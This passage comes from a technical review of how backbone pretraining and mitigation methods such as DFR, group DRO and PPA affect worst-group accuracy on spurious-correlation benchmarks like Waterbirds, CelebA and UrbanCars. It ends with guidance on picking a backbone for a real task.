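Sarridis and colleagues also made their own matched comparison, using seven groups of models. Within each group, the models share a family, resolution and patch size but differ in training data. They plot the scores without listing them and conclude that larger and curated datasets tend to produce more robust models. However, the groups don't hold image encoder size fixed, and the table above shows how much that size can matter.

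### DataComp-1B and CommonPool-1B

DataComp-1B and CommonPool-1B seem ideal for testing the effect of filtering. Sarridis and colleagues describe CommonPool as raw image-text data and DataComp as subsets filtered using an existing CLIP model's similarity score for each image and its caption. Models pretrained on either dataset average 62.0% on UrbanCars. On CelebA, the score is 81.1% with DataComp-1B and 52.7% with CommonPool-1B.

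The DataComp-1B and CommonPool-1B models almost certainly differ in more than their pretraining data. The DataComp-1B group includes CLIPA models as large as ViT-bigG, and one DataComp checkpoint was trained on 13 billion examples, judging by its OpenCLIP name. The DataComp benchmark's standard recipe at the 1B scale is a ViT-B/16 trained on about 1.3 billion examples. If the CommonPool-1B models follow that recipe, they are smaller on average and had about a tenth of the training. Their ImageNet accuracy is 23 points lower, which is consistent with smaller models and less training.

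CommonPool-12.8B is a better match for DataComp-1B because their models have similar ImageNet accuracy (74.7% and 77.3%). CommonPool-12.8B's WGA is 82.1% on CelebA, one point higher than DataComp-1B's, and 1.2 points lower than DataComp-1B's on UrbanCars. The 28-point gap on CelebA is therefore probably due to weaker models rather than a lack of filtering.

The CommonPool label may also cover some filtered datasets. The GitHub discussion thread *datasets for pretrained models* lists checkpoints at the smallest CommonPool scale named "image", "text" and "basic", which the DataComp benchmark uses as names for different filters, and one checkpoint with no filter name. If the larger scales have the same variants and the averages include them, the comparison is even weaker evidence about the effect of filtering.

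### OpenAI and LAION data

*When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (Zawish and Davy, 2026) compares CLIP models trained on OpenAI's 400 million image-text pairs with models of the same architecture trained on LAION-2B. The scores below are for models running FastV, which speeds up a transformer by dropping half of the image tokens at an intermediate layer.

| Benchmark | ViT-B/32, OpenAI | ViT-B/32, LAION-2B | ViT-L/14, OpenAI | ViT-L/14, LAION-2B |
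|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 37% | 25% | 52% | 58% |
| UrbanCars | 27% | 36% | 31% | 23% |
| CelebA | 79% | 69% | 80% | 75% |
| MetaShift | 76% | 79% | 90% | 83% |
| ImageNet-9 | 73% | 80% | 83% | 89% |

OpenAI's data and LAION-2B each did better in five of the ten comparisons. On Waterbirds, UrbanCars and MetaShift, the better dataset differed between ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14. At both model sizes, OpenAI's data did better on CelebA and LAION-2B did better on ImageNet-9, a test with swapped backgrounds. Dropping tokens can change worst-group accuracy by several points, so the uncompressed models might rank differently.

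The results also conflict with those of the larger study. For ViT-B/32 on UrbanCars, Sarridis and colleagues found a 36-point advantage for LAION-2B, while Zawish and Davy found a 9-point advantage. Sarridis and colleagues also found LAION-2B better on CelebA, where Zawish and Davy found it worse.

Zawish and Davy report a worst-group accuracy (WGA) of 22.8% on UrbanCars for the uncompressed ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B, while Sarridis and colleagues report 72.8% for what appears to be the same checkpoint. On CelebA, the two papers' scores are within 4 points of each other. Different prompts are a plausible cause of the UrbanCars gap. In the lower-scoring test, average accuracy was only 51.2%, about what guessing would achieve with two classes. The 50-point gap is larger than most of the differences between pretraining datasets, so UrbanCars scores from separate papers aren't comparable.

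Zawish and Davy also argue that image-text pretraining in general makes backgrounds too prominent, whichever dataset a model learned from. They divide each image into object and background patches and measure how similar each patch is to a general prompt such as "a photo of a bird". For $G$ groups, their statistic is

$$\mathrm{SIM} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\left(\bar{s}_{\mathrm{bg}}(g) - \bar{s}_{\mathrm{fg}}(g)\right)$$

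where $\bar{s}_{\mathrm{bg}}$ and $\bar{s}_{\mathrm{fg}}$ are the average similarities of the background and object patches. It was positive on Waterbirds and UrbanCars and negative on CelebA for all six CLIP models, including those trained on OpenAI's data.

This evidence is close to circular, because the procedure for finding the object already uses similarity to the prompt. It sorts the patches into three clusters and, on datasets where the background is the spurious feature, treats the cluster less similar to the prompt as the object. The background then scores higher almost by definition. The procedure reverses this rule for CelebA. A fair test would need object outlines from another source, such as the bird outlines that come with the Waterbirds photographs.

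### Objectives on a fixed ResNet-50

Izmailov and colleagues compared pretraining objectives while holding the architecture and pretraining images constant. They initialized a ResNet-50 with random weights or with weights from supervised, DINO, SimCLR or Barlow Twins pretraining on ImageNet-1k; the last three methods are self-supervised. They then trained each of the five models on Waterbirds, CelebA, satellite photographs and chest X-rays.

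The three self-supervised methods use altered copies of a photograph in different ways. SimCLR trains a network to produce similar representations for two copies of the same photograph and dissimilar ones for different photographs. Barlow Twins makes each feature agree across the two copies while discouraging different features from carrying the same information. DINO trains one network to predict the output of a slowly changing copy of itself.

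Supervised pretraining gave the best results overall, with self-supervised methods close behind. Random weights did much worse on Waterbirds and the satellite photographs. They also came last on CelebA, but by a much smaller margin, which fits Kirichenko and colleagues' results.

Overlap with ImageNet's bird classes may have favoured supervised pretraining on Waterbirds, but it can't explain supervised pretraining's lead on satellite photographs. The training settings may have helped supervised pretraining, because Izmailov and colleagues used settings from earlier work on supervised ResNet-50s and didn't tune them for each starting point.

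The test is also fairly narrow. It covers one convolutional network and 1.3 million images, while a main advantage of self-supervised pretraining is that it can use far larger unlabeled collections. It also measures only the quality of the features, not how much a classifier relies on the background after ordinary training.

### Battle of the Backbones

*Battle of the Backbones* (Goldblum, Souri and colleagues, 2023), a much broader comparison, found that dataset size explains most of the apparent advantage of supervised pretraining. It covered more than 1,500 training runs on classification, object detection, image retrieval and other tasks. To combine results from different tasks, the researchers converted each score to the number of standard deviations above or below the average backbone.

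The best backbones overall were a ConvNeXt-Base and a SwinV2-Base, both pretrained with supervision on ImageNet-21k, followed by a CLIP ViT-Base. All three were pretrained on far more data than most of the self-supervised models, which mainly used ImageNet-1k. Among ViT-Base backbones, self-supervised models did better than supervised models trained on ImageNet-1k but worse than supervised models trained on ImageNet-21k.

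More pretraining data seemed to help vision transformers more than convolutional networks. The rank correlation between pretraining-set size and overall performance was 0.72 for the transformers and 0.33 for the convolutional networks. Backbones with generative objectives, which train them to reconstruct or produce images, did worse than the others. Stable Diffusion's encoder was one of these weaker backbones despite its large training set, but it was tested on only some of the tasks.

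Supervised pretraining therefore leads slightly in one study and trails in the other when the amount of data is similar. The architecture may explain this, since Izmailov and colleagues used a ResNet-50 and ViT-Base is a transformer. The two studies also measure different things. Goldblum and colleagues report no worst-group accuracy in their main results and list model biases as a topic for further work. Their robustness tests use sketches, artistic renditions and other unusual images, not groups defined by a spurious feature.

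Their ranking probably predicts DFR scores, which tend to rise with average accuracy, better than it predicts WGA under ERM or in zero-shot use on UrbanCars.

### Zero-shot gaps and newer image-text models

Image-text pretraining does not by itself prevent large differences between groups. In 2022, Zhang and Ré, in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, tested 11 pretrained models on nine benchmarks and found gaps of up to 80.7 points between average accuracy and WGA. They give detailed results for CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder:

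| Benchmark | Difference between groups | Zero-shot average | Zero-shot WGA | Gap in points | Linear-probe WGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 92.2% | 36.6% | 55.6 | 7.9% |
| CelebA | Gender | 81.9% | 74.0% | 7.9 | 11.9% |
| CIFAR-10.02 | Source of the images | 69.9% | 39.1% | 30.8 | 51.3% |
| Living-17 | Subclass | 86.7% | 6.0% | 80.7 | 53.3% |

The relevant figure for spurious features is the 55.6-point gap on Waterbirds. The 80.7-point gap is on Living-17, which has broad classes such as "ape" and groups that are subclasses, such as gibbons and gorillas. That gap is not evidence of spurious reliance, because a model can fail on a subclass when the broad class name doesn't describe it well.

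On CelebA, CLIP's worst-group accuracy (WGA) fell from 74.0% with zero-shot classification to 11.9% with a linear probe trained on the same frozen embeddings. The image encoder was identical in both tests, so the drop comes from the probe and its skewed training data. Zero-shot results alone would have greatly understated the risk of ordinary downstream training on this backbone.

The probe's 7.9% on Waterbirds is also far below the 60.2% that Darbinyan and colleagues measured for an ImageNet ResNet-50. We can't attribute the whole 52-point difference to the supervised objective, because the two networks learned from different data and the probes differ in training and preprocessing. Setlur and colleagues reached 70.7% with a linear probe on a larger CLIP model. Zhang and Ré also reached 60.8% by using ERM to train a small two-layer network on the same ResNet-50 embeddings as the 7.9% probe,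 so those embeddings contained enough information to recognize many more of the birds.

SigLIP and SigLIP2 allow a rough comparison of two image-text objectives with similar data. SigLIP2 adds captioning and self-supervised losses to SigLIP's, and Sarridis and colleagues list WebLI-10B as the training data for both. Four of their pairs have the same image encoder and resolution:

| Image encoder | Image width | UrbanCars WGA, SigLIP | UrbanCars WGA, SigLIP2 | Change, CelebA WGA | Change, ImageNet accuracy |
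|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 256 | 61.6% | 82.4% | +0.1 | +3.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 384 | 67.2% | 78.4% | −0.7 | +2.2 |
| ViT-L/16 | 256 | 36.8% | 34.4% | −0.4 | +1.9 |
| ViT-L/16 | 384 | 56.8% | 38.4% | +1.2 | +1.1 |

SigLIP2 was more accurate on ImageNet than the earlier release in every pair, and CelebA WGA hardly changed. On UrbanCars, its WGA was 11 to 21 points higher at the base size and 2 to 18 points lower at the large size, an average gain of 2.8 points. The newer training recipe therefore has no consistent effect on UrbanCars WGA. The mix of training data may also have changed between the two releases, so even these pairs aren't fully matched.

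PE averaged 70.2% on UrbanCars, 10 points higher than SigLIP2, but 72.3% on CelebA, 14 points lower. Sarridis and colleagues tested only five PE models, and no other family in their study used the same data, so it is unclear whether the objective, the data or the architecture caused these differences.

DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from images alone, so a fair test against SigLIP2 and PE would train the same kind of linear probe on frozen image encoders of similar size. The results would still reflect complete pretraining recipes, since these models also learned from different images.

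### Text encoders

Pretraining matters at least as much for text. Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned language models on MultiNLI, where negation words are the spurious feature. BERT-Base had a WGA of 26.0% from random weights, 66.1% after pretraining on English Wikipedia and books, and 62.1% after pretraining on Wikipedia in many languages. After DFR, the two pretrained versions had WGAs of 73.8% and 72.0%. The choice between these datasets therefore mattered far less than pretraining.

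DeBERTa, a later language model, did considerably better than BERT:

| Model | WGA with ERM | DFR WGA before fine-tuning | DFR WGA after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 66.1% | 37.4% | 73.8% |
| BERT-Large | 70.6% | 34.4% | 76.6% |
| DeBERTa-Base | 80.4% | 58.5% | 82.3% |
| DeBERTa-Large | 81.2% | 61.8% | 84.8% |

DeBERTa-Base beat BERT-Large by 9.8 points under ERM, so DeBERTa's changes to architecture and pretraining helped more than using a larger BERT. These results can't separate the effects of those two changes. Fine-tuning added 23 to 42 points to the DFR scores, whereas most image backbones gained little from it on Waterbirds. For this text task, testing only the frozen encoder would miss much of what the model learns during fine-tuning.

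## Weighing the backbone against the mitigation method

On Waterbirds, switching to a stronger backbone raises worst-group accuracy (WGA) about as much as adding a mitigation method does. On CelebA, the method matters far more than the backbone. Both results come from experiments by Izmailov and colleagues (2022), and the Waterbirds scores are below.

| Backbone and pretraining data | ERM | Group DRO | ERM, then DFR |
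|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1k | 68.8% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| ConvNeXt Large, ImageNet-22k and ImageNet-1k | 88.9% | not tested | 97.2% |

Replacing ERM with group DRO on the ResNet-50 adds 21.8 points, and replacing the ResNet-50 with the ConvNeXt under ERM adds 20.1. The ConvNeXt with DFR is 28.4 points above the ResNet-50 with ERM, well short of 41.9, the sum of the two separate gains. But this comparison mixes group DRO with DFR, which has the advantage of training the last layer on group-labelled validation images.

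Applying DFR to both backbones gives a cleaner comparison. DFR adds 22.3 points to the ResNet-50 and 8.3 to the ConvNeXt, which cuts the ConvNeXt's lead from 20.1 points under ERM to 6.1. The two backbones still differ in architecture, size and pretraining data, and the ConvNeXt's advantage would probably be smaller on other tasks because ImageNet-22k overlaps with Waterbirds.

On CelebA, the ResNet-50 scored 44.0% with ERM, 90.6% with group DRO and 89.4% with DFR. None of the 78 backbones exceeded 51% with ERM, while the best score after DFR was 92.2%. Replacing the ResNet-50 with another backbone therefore adds at most 7 points under ERM, while keeping it and applying DFR adds 45. Even balancing the two hair-colour classes and stopping training early raised the ResNet-50 to 76.8%, though the score varied widely between runs and the stopping point depended on group labels in the validation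 set.

### What the downstream data teach the classifier

A likely reason for the difference is that ERM learns the proportions in the training data as well as the classes. Suppose a classifier can see the background and has some evidence about the bird. Let $\Lambda(x)$ be the likelihood ratio: the probability of that evidence for a waterbird divided by its probability for a landbird. The training set has 3,498 landbirds and 56 waterbirds on land. To minimize average error, the classifier should call a bird on land a waterbird only if

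$$\Lambda(x) > \frac{3498}{56} \approx 62$$

On CelebA, the same rule requires a likelihood ratio above $66874/1387$, or about 48, to classify a man as blond. Training on groups of equal size, as DFR does, lowers both thresholds to 1.

Since the thresholds are similar, the proportions alone can't explain why a better backbone helps more on Waterbirds. The difference probably comes from the backbone's effect on the evidence. A bird's species determines its class, so a backbone that recognizes the species can push $\Lambda$ far above 62. Hair colour has borderline cases that no backbone can resolve. Average accuracy on CelebA was 96.2% for a ConvNeXt XLarge and 95.45% for the ResNet-101 with the best WGA, so the larger network was not much better at recognizing blond hair.

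A rough model shows how much this could matter. Assume that $\ln \Lambda$ is normally distributed in each class, with standard deviation $d$ and means $d^2/2$ and $-d^2/2$. At threshold $T$, accuracy on the rare group is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{d}{2} - \frac{\ln T}{d}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At $T = 1$ this is $\Phi(d/2)$, so a DFR score provides an estimate of $d$, and the formula then predicts the ERM score.

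| Benchmark and backbone | DFR WGA | Predicted ERM WGA | Measured ERM WGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 91.1% | 43% | 68.8% |
| Waterbirds, ConvNeXt Large | 97.2% | 80% | 88.9% |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 89.4% | 38% | 44.0% |
| CelebA, ConvNeXt Large | 92.2% | 52% | at most 51% |

The model predicts worse results on Waterbirds than were observed, perhaps because networks that fit every training image don't follow the proportions so closely. It does predict a much larger benefit from the ConvNeXt on Waterbirds than on CelebA, and it shows how a gain of a few points in DFR WGA can become a gain of 20 or more under ERM. The high scores on grey hair in Ghosal and colleagues' version of CelebA fit the same explanation, since exceptions were much more common in their training data.

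*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) tested a more general form of this idea. It distinguishes two kinds of change between training and test data. The test images may contain something new, such as night scenes when the model was trained on daytime photographs, or they may contain the same groups as the training data in different proportions. Waterbirds and CelebA are examples of the second kind, because every group appears in training.

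Cohen-Wang and colleagues made four altered versions of ImageNet. Two changed only proportions. In one, a colour tint was correlated with the class in training but not in testing, and in the other, the class frequencies changed. The other two introduced something new at test time, either a random tint or upside-down images. The researchers fine-tuned two pretrained versions of a ViT-B/32 and compared them with the same network trained from scratch. At a given accuracy on ordinary images, pretraining helped substantially with the new tint and the upside-down images, but hardly at all when only proportions changed. Varying the strength of the bias made no difference.

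Their theory uses logistic regression on data that lie in a subspace $W$. If training starts from weights $w_{\mathrm{init}}$, gradient descent ends at

$$\hat{w} = w^* + P_{W^\perp} w_{\mathrm{init}}$$

where $w^*$ depends only on the downstream data and $P_{W^\perp}$ keeps the part of the initial weights that is orthogonal to $W$. Pretraining therefore affects the model's behaviour only in directions that the downstream data never cover. This extends the argument that Salman and colleagues made about cues absent from the downstream data.

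Despite this result, a better backbone could still raise WGA on Waterbirds. The comparison holds ordinary accuracy fixed, whereas a better backbone can recognize birds more accurately in every group. The linear model also leaves out better features, the main benefit of pretraining a deep network. The experiments don't test whether stronger backbones do better than weaker ones, because they only compare pretrained networks with untrained ones.

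Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that pretraining and methods against dataset bias have complementary benefits, which supports using both. They also report that fine-tuning on 64 carefully de-biased hair-colour examples gave a more robust model than fine-tuning on all of CelebA.

### What group DRO changes

Group DRO trains the network on whichever group currently has the highest loss. Write $L_g(\theta)$ for the average loss on group $g$ of a network with weights $\theta$, and $n_g$ for the group's size in the training set. With a constant $C$ that the experimenter tunes, group DRO solves

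$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \left( L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right)$$

The last term is larger for smaller groups because they tend to generalize worse. With $C = 1$, it adds 0.13 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.02 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training has to fit the waterbirds more closely.

Much of group DRO's benefit depends on early stopping. When Izmailov and colleagues trained it for the full number of epochs, its WGA was 68.5% on Waterbirds, no better than ERM, and 66.3% on CelebA. The scores above 90% come from the checkpoints with the best validation WGA. They also tuned group DRO's learning rate, weight decay and $C$ by validation WGA but left ERM untuned, so some of the 21.8-point gain comes from model selection.

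To test whether group DRO improves the features, they applied DFR to the networks it had trained. On Waterbirds, WGA was 90%, compared with 91.1% for features from ERM. On CelebA, group DRO's features were ahead by 1.7 points. Across their six datasets, no mitigation method they tried improved on ERM by more than 1 to 2 points after DFR. Retraining the last layer also failed to improve the best group DRO models, which suggests that group DRO had already found nearly the best last-layer weights. They conclude that group DRO works mainly by improving the last layer.

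That conclusion may not hold for methods that act on the features directly. In *BiasFlow* (2026), a backbone trained with group DRO reached a WGA of only 40.7%, but adding a regularizer on the backbone's features raised this to 64.1%.

### Strong embeddings without group labels

If group DRO mostly corrects the last layer, it might be unnecessary for a backbone with good enough features. Mehta, Albiero and colleagues (2022) argued this in *You Only Need a Good Embeddings Extractor to Fix Spurious Correlations*. They froze 18 networks, some in several pretrained versions, and trained a linear classifier on top of each version using the skewed Waterbirds training set. Some versions were pretrained on SWAG, a large collection of images labelled with hashtags, and some of these were then trained further on ImageNet.

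| Backbone | ImageNet only | SWAG only | SWAG, then ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 69.7% | not tested | not tested |
| ViT-B/16 | 65.3% | 74.9% | 77.8% |
| ViT-L/16 | 66.7% | 78.9% | 87.1% |
| ViT-H/14 | not tested | 82.1% | 90.1% |
| RegNetY-16GF | 64.6% | 80.8% | 83.1% |
| RegNetY-32GF | 67.2% | 83.0% | 85.7% |
| RegNetY-128GF | not tested | 84.4% | 87.4% |

The ViT-H/14 probe reaches 90.1%, slightly above the 89.2% that Mehta and colleagues cite for group DRO with a ResNet-50. The difference is smaller than the standard error of about 1.2 points, but the probe uses no group labels in training and doesn't update the backbone. Its tuning still relied on group labels, because Mehta and colleagues chose the learning rate and weight decay by WGA.

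This comparison changes both the backbone and the method. On the same ResNet-50, the linear probe is 19.5 points behind group DRO. Mehta and colleagues didn't apply a mitigation method to the ViT-H/14, so their results show that a strong backbone can make up for ordinary training, but they don't show whether mitigation would help further.

The final round of ImageNet training raised WGA by 2 to 8 points in all six backbones. Better features in general could explain this, but so could training on ImageNet's bird classes, which overlap with those in Waterbirds. Because of this overlap, Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as a primary measure of feature learning. Mehta and colleagues tested only Waterbirds, so the claim in their title is broader than their evidence supports, and the CelebA results from Izmailov and colleagues count against it.

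### Project-Probe-Aggregate

More recent methods start from strong backbones. Zhu, Cui and colleagues presented *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (PPA) at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in 2025. PPA trains only a linear classifier on frozen CLIP features and works without group labels in the training set:

1. Project. PPA removes the directions that correspond to the class names from the image features. If the rows of $Z$ are the text embeddings of the class names, it multiplies each feature vector by $\Pi = I - Z^\top (ZZ^\top)^{-1} Z$. A classifier trained on what is left has to rely more on the background.
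2. Probe. Images that this biased classifier gets wrong probably belong to the rare groups. PPA splits each class into images it got right and images it got wrong, then trains a second classifier to predict these inferred groups, with a correction for their sizes.
3. Aggregate. PPA adds up the weights of the inferred groups in each class, which leaves an ordinary classifier with one set of weights per class.

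With a CLIP ResNet-50, the first classifier misclassified 45 of the 56 waterbirds on land (80.4%), the worst group in the Waterbirds training set. True group labels would have raised the final worst-group accuracy only from 84.3% to 86.8%.

Zhu and colleagues compared PPA with a plain linear probe on five CLIP image encoders:

| CLIP image encoder | Waterbirds WGA, plain probe | Waterbirds WGA, PPA | Gain in points |
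|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9% | 84.3% | 76.4 |
| ViT-B/32 | 56.8% | 83.5% | 26.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 62.9% | 83.6% | 20.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | 65.9% | 87.2% | 21.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 66.5% | 84.4% | 17.9 |

With plain probes, the five backbones score from 7.9% to 66.5%, but with PPA they all score within 4 points of one another. Four of them gain between 18 and 27 points. The ResNet-50 gains far more, but its gain is suspect because its plain-probe score of 7.9% is identical to the one Zhang and Ré reported in 2022, and the closely related ResNet-101 scored 62.9%. Zhu and colleagues may have taken the lower score from the earlier paper, where the probe may have been trained differently.

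On CelebA, the method again matters more than the backbone. Replacing the ResNet-50 with a ViT-L/14 raised the plain probe from 11.9% to 28.3%, while PPA reached 91.1% on the ResNet-50 and 90.4% on the ViT-L/14. On Waterbirds, PPA lowered average accuracy from 93.5% to 88.3% with the ResNet-50 and from 97.6% to 94.6% with the ViT-L/14. Zhu and colleagues selected models by validation WGA, so PPA still needs some group labels.

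### Background-invariant pretraining

A backbone can't be cleanly separated from a mitigation method that changes it before any downstream training. Zaazou and Thomas (2026) use such a method in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*. They found that CLIP and SigLIP2 embeddings of a scene are close to the sum of the embeddings of its object and its background. Averaging over many backgrounds should therefore leave mostly the object.

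Their method, Background-invariant Anchor Pre-training (BAP), uses this in two phases. It first pastes a cut-out object onto $K$ random backgrounds, passes the composites through the frozen image encoder and averages the embeddings to get an anchor $a$ for that object. It then trains the encoder to map the same object on new backgrounds $\hat{x}_m$ to the anchor, by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L} = 1 - \frac{f_\theta(\hat{x}_m)^\top a}{\lVert f_\theta(\hat{x}_m)\rVert \, \lVert a \rVert}$$

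An engineer can then train ordinary linear probes on the new encoder for several related tasks. Zaazou and Thomas also trained a control on the same composites with ordinary class labels, to measure how much of the benefit comes from the images alone. The table gives worst-group accuracy (WGA) for ViT-B/16 encoders on the usual Waterbirds data and on a version where every training image has the expected background.

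| Linear probe on | CLIP, 95% match | CLIP, 100% match | SigLIP2, 95% match | SigLIP2, 100% match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original encoder | 61.6% | 24.5% | 67.4% | 21.9% |
| Control encoder | 82.7% | 71.4% | 88.3% | 76.8% |
| BAP encoder | 92.1% | 91.8% | 93.2% | 92.7% |

On the usual data, BAP added 30.5 points to CLIP and 25.8 to SigLIP2. The control added 21.1 and 20.9, so most of the gain comes from training on birds with random backgrounds. The anchors matter more when the downstream data contain no exceptions. In that case, BAP scored 16 to 20 points higher than the control.

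Removing the exceptions also tests the explanation for the CelebA results. Without them, the original encoders lost 37 to 46 points. Zaazou and Thomas repeated the 100% test with CLIP encoders pretrained on four different datasets, and plain probes scored between 19.6% and 22.3% in every case. The choice of pretraining data made almost no difference once the downstream data had no exceptions that favored relying on the bird.

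Results on real photographs are more informative than the Waterbirds scores because BAP's training composites come from the same two collections of birds and scenes as Waterbirds. BAP improved WGA by more than 10 points on two pairs of birds from CounterAnimal. On photographs of cars and trucks from NICO++, it gained 30 points over the original CLIP encoder, even though its training composites included no trucks.

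BAP is still a specialized remedy. It requires cut-out objects, although 50 of them were enough to come within 3 points of the full result. It also makes the encoder worse at recognizing scenes. Zaazou and Thomas say it would not work on CelebA, where the spurious feature is part of the person and can't be swapped like a background.

### Whether gains shrink as backbones improve

Gains from mitigation, measured in percentage points, tend to shrink as backbones improve, because a strong backbone leaves less room for improvement. The share of errors that mitigation removes is more stable. If WGA rises from $a$ to $b$, that share is $(b-a)/(100-a)$. The table shows this share for DFR, which three of the papers together tested on several backbones. ERM here means full fine-tuning for Izmailov and colleagues and a linear probe for the others.

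| Benchmark and backbone | Source | WGA, ERM | WGA, DFR | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, CLIP ResNet-50 | Zhu and colleagues | 7.9% | 73.2% | 65.3 | 71% |
| Waterbirds, CLIP ConvNeXt | Zaazou and Thomas | 57.1% | 91.3% | 34.2 | 80% |
| Waterbirds, CLIP ViT-B/16 | Zaazou and Thomas | 61.6% | 91.3% | 29.7 | 77% |
| Waterbirds, CLIP ViT-L/14 | Zhu and colleagues | 65.9% | 89.7% | 23.8 | 70% |
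| Waterbirds, SigLIP2 ViT-B/16 | Zaazou and Thomas | 67.4% | 92.2% | 24.8 | 76% |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | Izmailov and colleagues | 68.8% | 91.1% | 22.3 | 71% |
| Waterbirds, ConvNeXt Large | Izmailov and colleagues | 88.9% | 97.2% | 8.3 | 75% |
| CelebA, CLIP ResNet-50 | Zhu and colleagues | 11.9% | 80.0% | 68.1 | 77% |
| CelebA, CLIP ViT-L/14 | Zhu and colleagues | 28.3% | 85.6% | 57.3 | 80% |
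| CelebA, ResNet-50 | Izmailov and colleagues | 44.0% | 89.4% | 45.4 | 81% |

DFR removed between 70% and 81% of the worst-group errors in every case, although the gains in worst-group accuracy ranged from 8 to 68 points. For the ConvNeXt Large, a gain of 8.3 points cut the errors from about 71 to 18 on the 642 test images of waterbirds on land, if that was the worst group both before and after DFR. Mitigation is therefore still useful with a strong backbone. Another method, from *Let Samples Speak* (2025), raised the worst-group accuracy of a ViT-S on Waterbirds from 67.1% to 89.1%, which removed a similar share of the errors (67%).

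The share of worst-group errors that DFR removes depends on the benchmark, though. On the text task MultiNLI, DFR removed 23% of BERT-Base's worst-group errors (7.7 points) and 19% of DeBERTa-Large's (3.6 points). A stronger text backbone can also gain more. *UNMASK* (2026) found that DFR improved RoBERTa by about 16 points on CivilComments and the older BERT by about 13.

Some mitigation methods can make a strong backbone worse. PRISM uses a language model to list likely spurious features, then removes the corresponding directions from CLIP's embeddings. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* tested it on UrbanCars with a linear classifier on frozen CLIP features. Worst-group accuracy was 38.7% without PRISM and 3.2% with it. Giving PRISM the two actual spurious cues, the background and the added object, raised accuracy only to 17.7%. The directions for these cues overlap,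 with a cosine similarity of 0.58, so removing one may leave part of the other for the classifier to use.

The best method can also change with the backbone. Zhu and colleagues compared 15 methods on two CLIP backbones and three benchmarks. On Waterbirds, PPA scored highest with the ResNet-50, at 84.3%, while group DRO scored 75.1%. With the ViT-L/14, group DRO scored highest, at 90.8%, and PPA scored 87.2%. A ranking of methods on an old ResNet-50 is therefore weak evidence of which method suits a newer backbone.

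Papers that use a newer backbone may not rerun competing methods on it. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) uses a ViT-B/16 but takes its baseline scores from the original papers where it can, so some of its reported gains may come from differences in training settings, and possibly in backbones.

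## Picking a backbone for a real task

Practitioners usually pick the most accurate backbone. This works fairly well if they will retrain the last layer on group-balanced data, but it is unreliable for zero-shot classification. It also doesn't account for spurious cues that the common benchmarks don't cover, such as the camera or hospital that produced an image.

### Accuracy on the downstream task

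Izmailov and colleagues compared each model's average accuracy, measured on data like the training set, with its worst-group accuracy under ERM and after DFR. An engineer can measure this average accuracy on ordinary held-out images, without group labels.

| Dataset | Models | Relation of average accuracy to WGA under ERM | Relation to WGA after DFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 78 | Loose, especially among models with a WGA near 20% | Close to linear |
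| CelebA | 78 | Loose, especially among the best models | Close to linear |
| Satellite photographs | 40 | Linear | Close to linear |
| Chest X-rays (worst-group AUC) | 40 | Roughly linear | No strong linear relation |

After deep feature reweighting (DFR), the models with the best average accuracy also had the best worst-group accuracy on three of the four datasets. This makes sense because DFR replaces the last layer's weighting of the spurious feature, and average accuracy barely reflects that weighting.

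The chest X-ray models are the exception, as DFR seldom improved them. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that the models' last layers already weighted the features correctly. Another possible reason is that the data used for DFR included no healthy patients with a chest drain.

The 78 models range from AlexNet to ConvNeXt XLarge. A strong correlation over such a wide range doesn't show that accuracy can rank two good candidates half a point apart. DFR also needs group labels, so average accuracy is the best guide for people who already have the labels to measure WGA directly.

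### ImageNet accuracy

ImageNet accuracy is easier to look up but a weaker guide. Sarridis and colleagues found that its rank correlation with zero-shot worst-group accuracy was 0.68 on CelebA and 0.27 on UrbanCars. Squaring these correlations shows that the ImageNet ranking accounts for about 46% of the variation in the CelebA ranking but only 7% in the UrbanCars ranking.

Sarridis and colleagues therefore looked for models that do well on all three benchmarks. They found seven Pareto-optimal models, meaning that for each one, no other model is at least as good on every benchmark and better on at least one. Six models are in the top 20 on both CelebA and UrbanCars, but only two of those are also Pareto-optimal. In the table, SO400M is a vision transformer with about 400 million parameters, and all SigLIP and SigLIP2 models were trained on WebLI-10B.

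| Model | Image width | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA WGA | UrbanCars WGA | Pareto-optimal | Top 20 on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP SO400M/14 | 384 | 83.1% | 89.2% | 86.4% | Yes | Yes |
| CLIP ViT-H/14, DFN-5B | 224 | 83.4% | 87.0% | 84.8% | Yes | Yes |
| SigLIP2 ViT-B/16 | 224 | 79.2% | 87.2% | 83.2% | No | Yes |
| SigLIP SO400M/14 | 378 | 83.1% | 88.3% | 81.6% | No | Yes |
| SigLIP SO400M/16, multilingual | 256 | 81.5% | 87.8% | 80.0% | No | Yes |
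| CLIP ViT-bigG/14, LAION-2B | 224 | 80.1% | 87.6% | 78.4% | No | Yes |
| CLIP ViT-H/14, DFN-5B | 378 | 84.3% | 86.1% | 78.4% | Yes | No |
| SigLIP2 ViT-g/16 | 384 | 85.0% | 85.8% | 73.6% | Yes | No |
| SigLIP2 SO400M/16 | 512 | 84.3% | 86.6% | 64.0% | Yes | No |
| SigLIP2 ViT-g/16 | 256 | 84.5% | 85.9% | 50.4% | Yes | No |
| SigLIP2 SO400M/16 | 384 | 84.2% | 87.3% | 48.8% | Yes | No |

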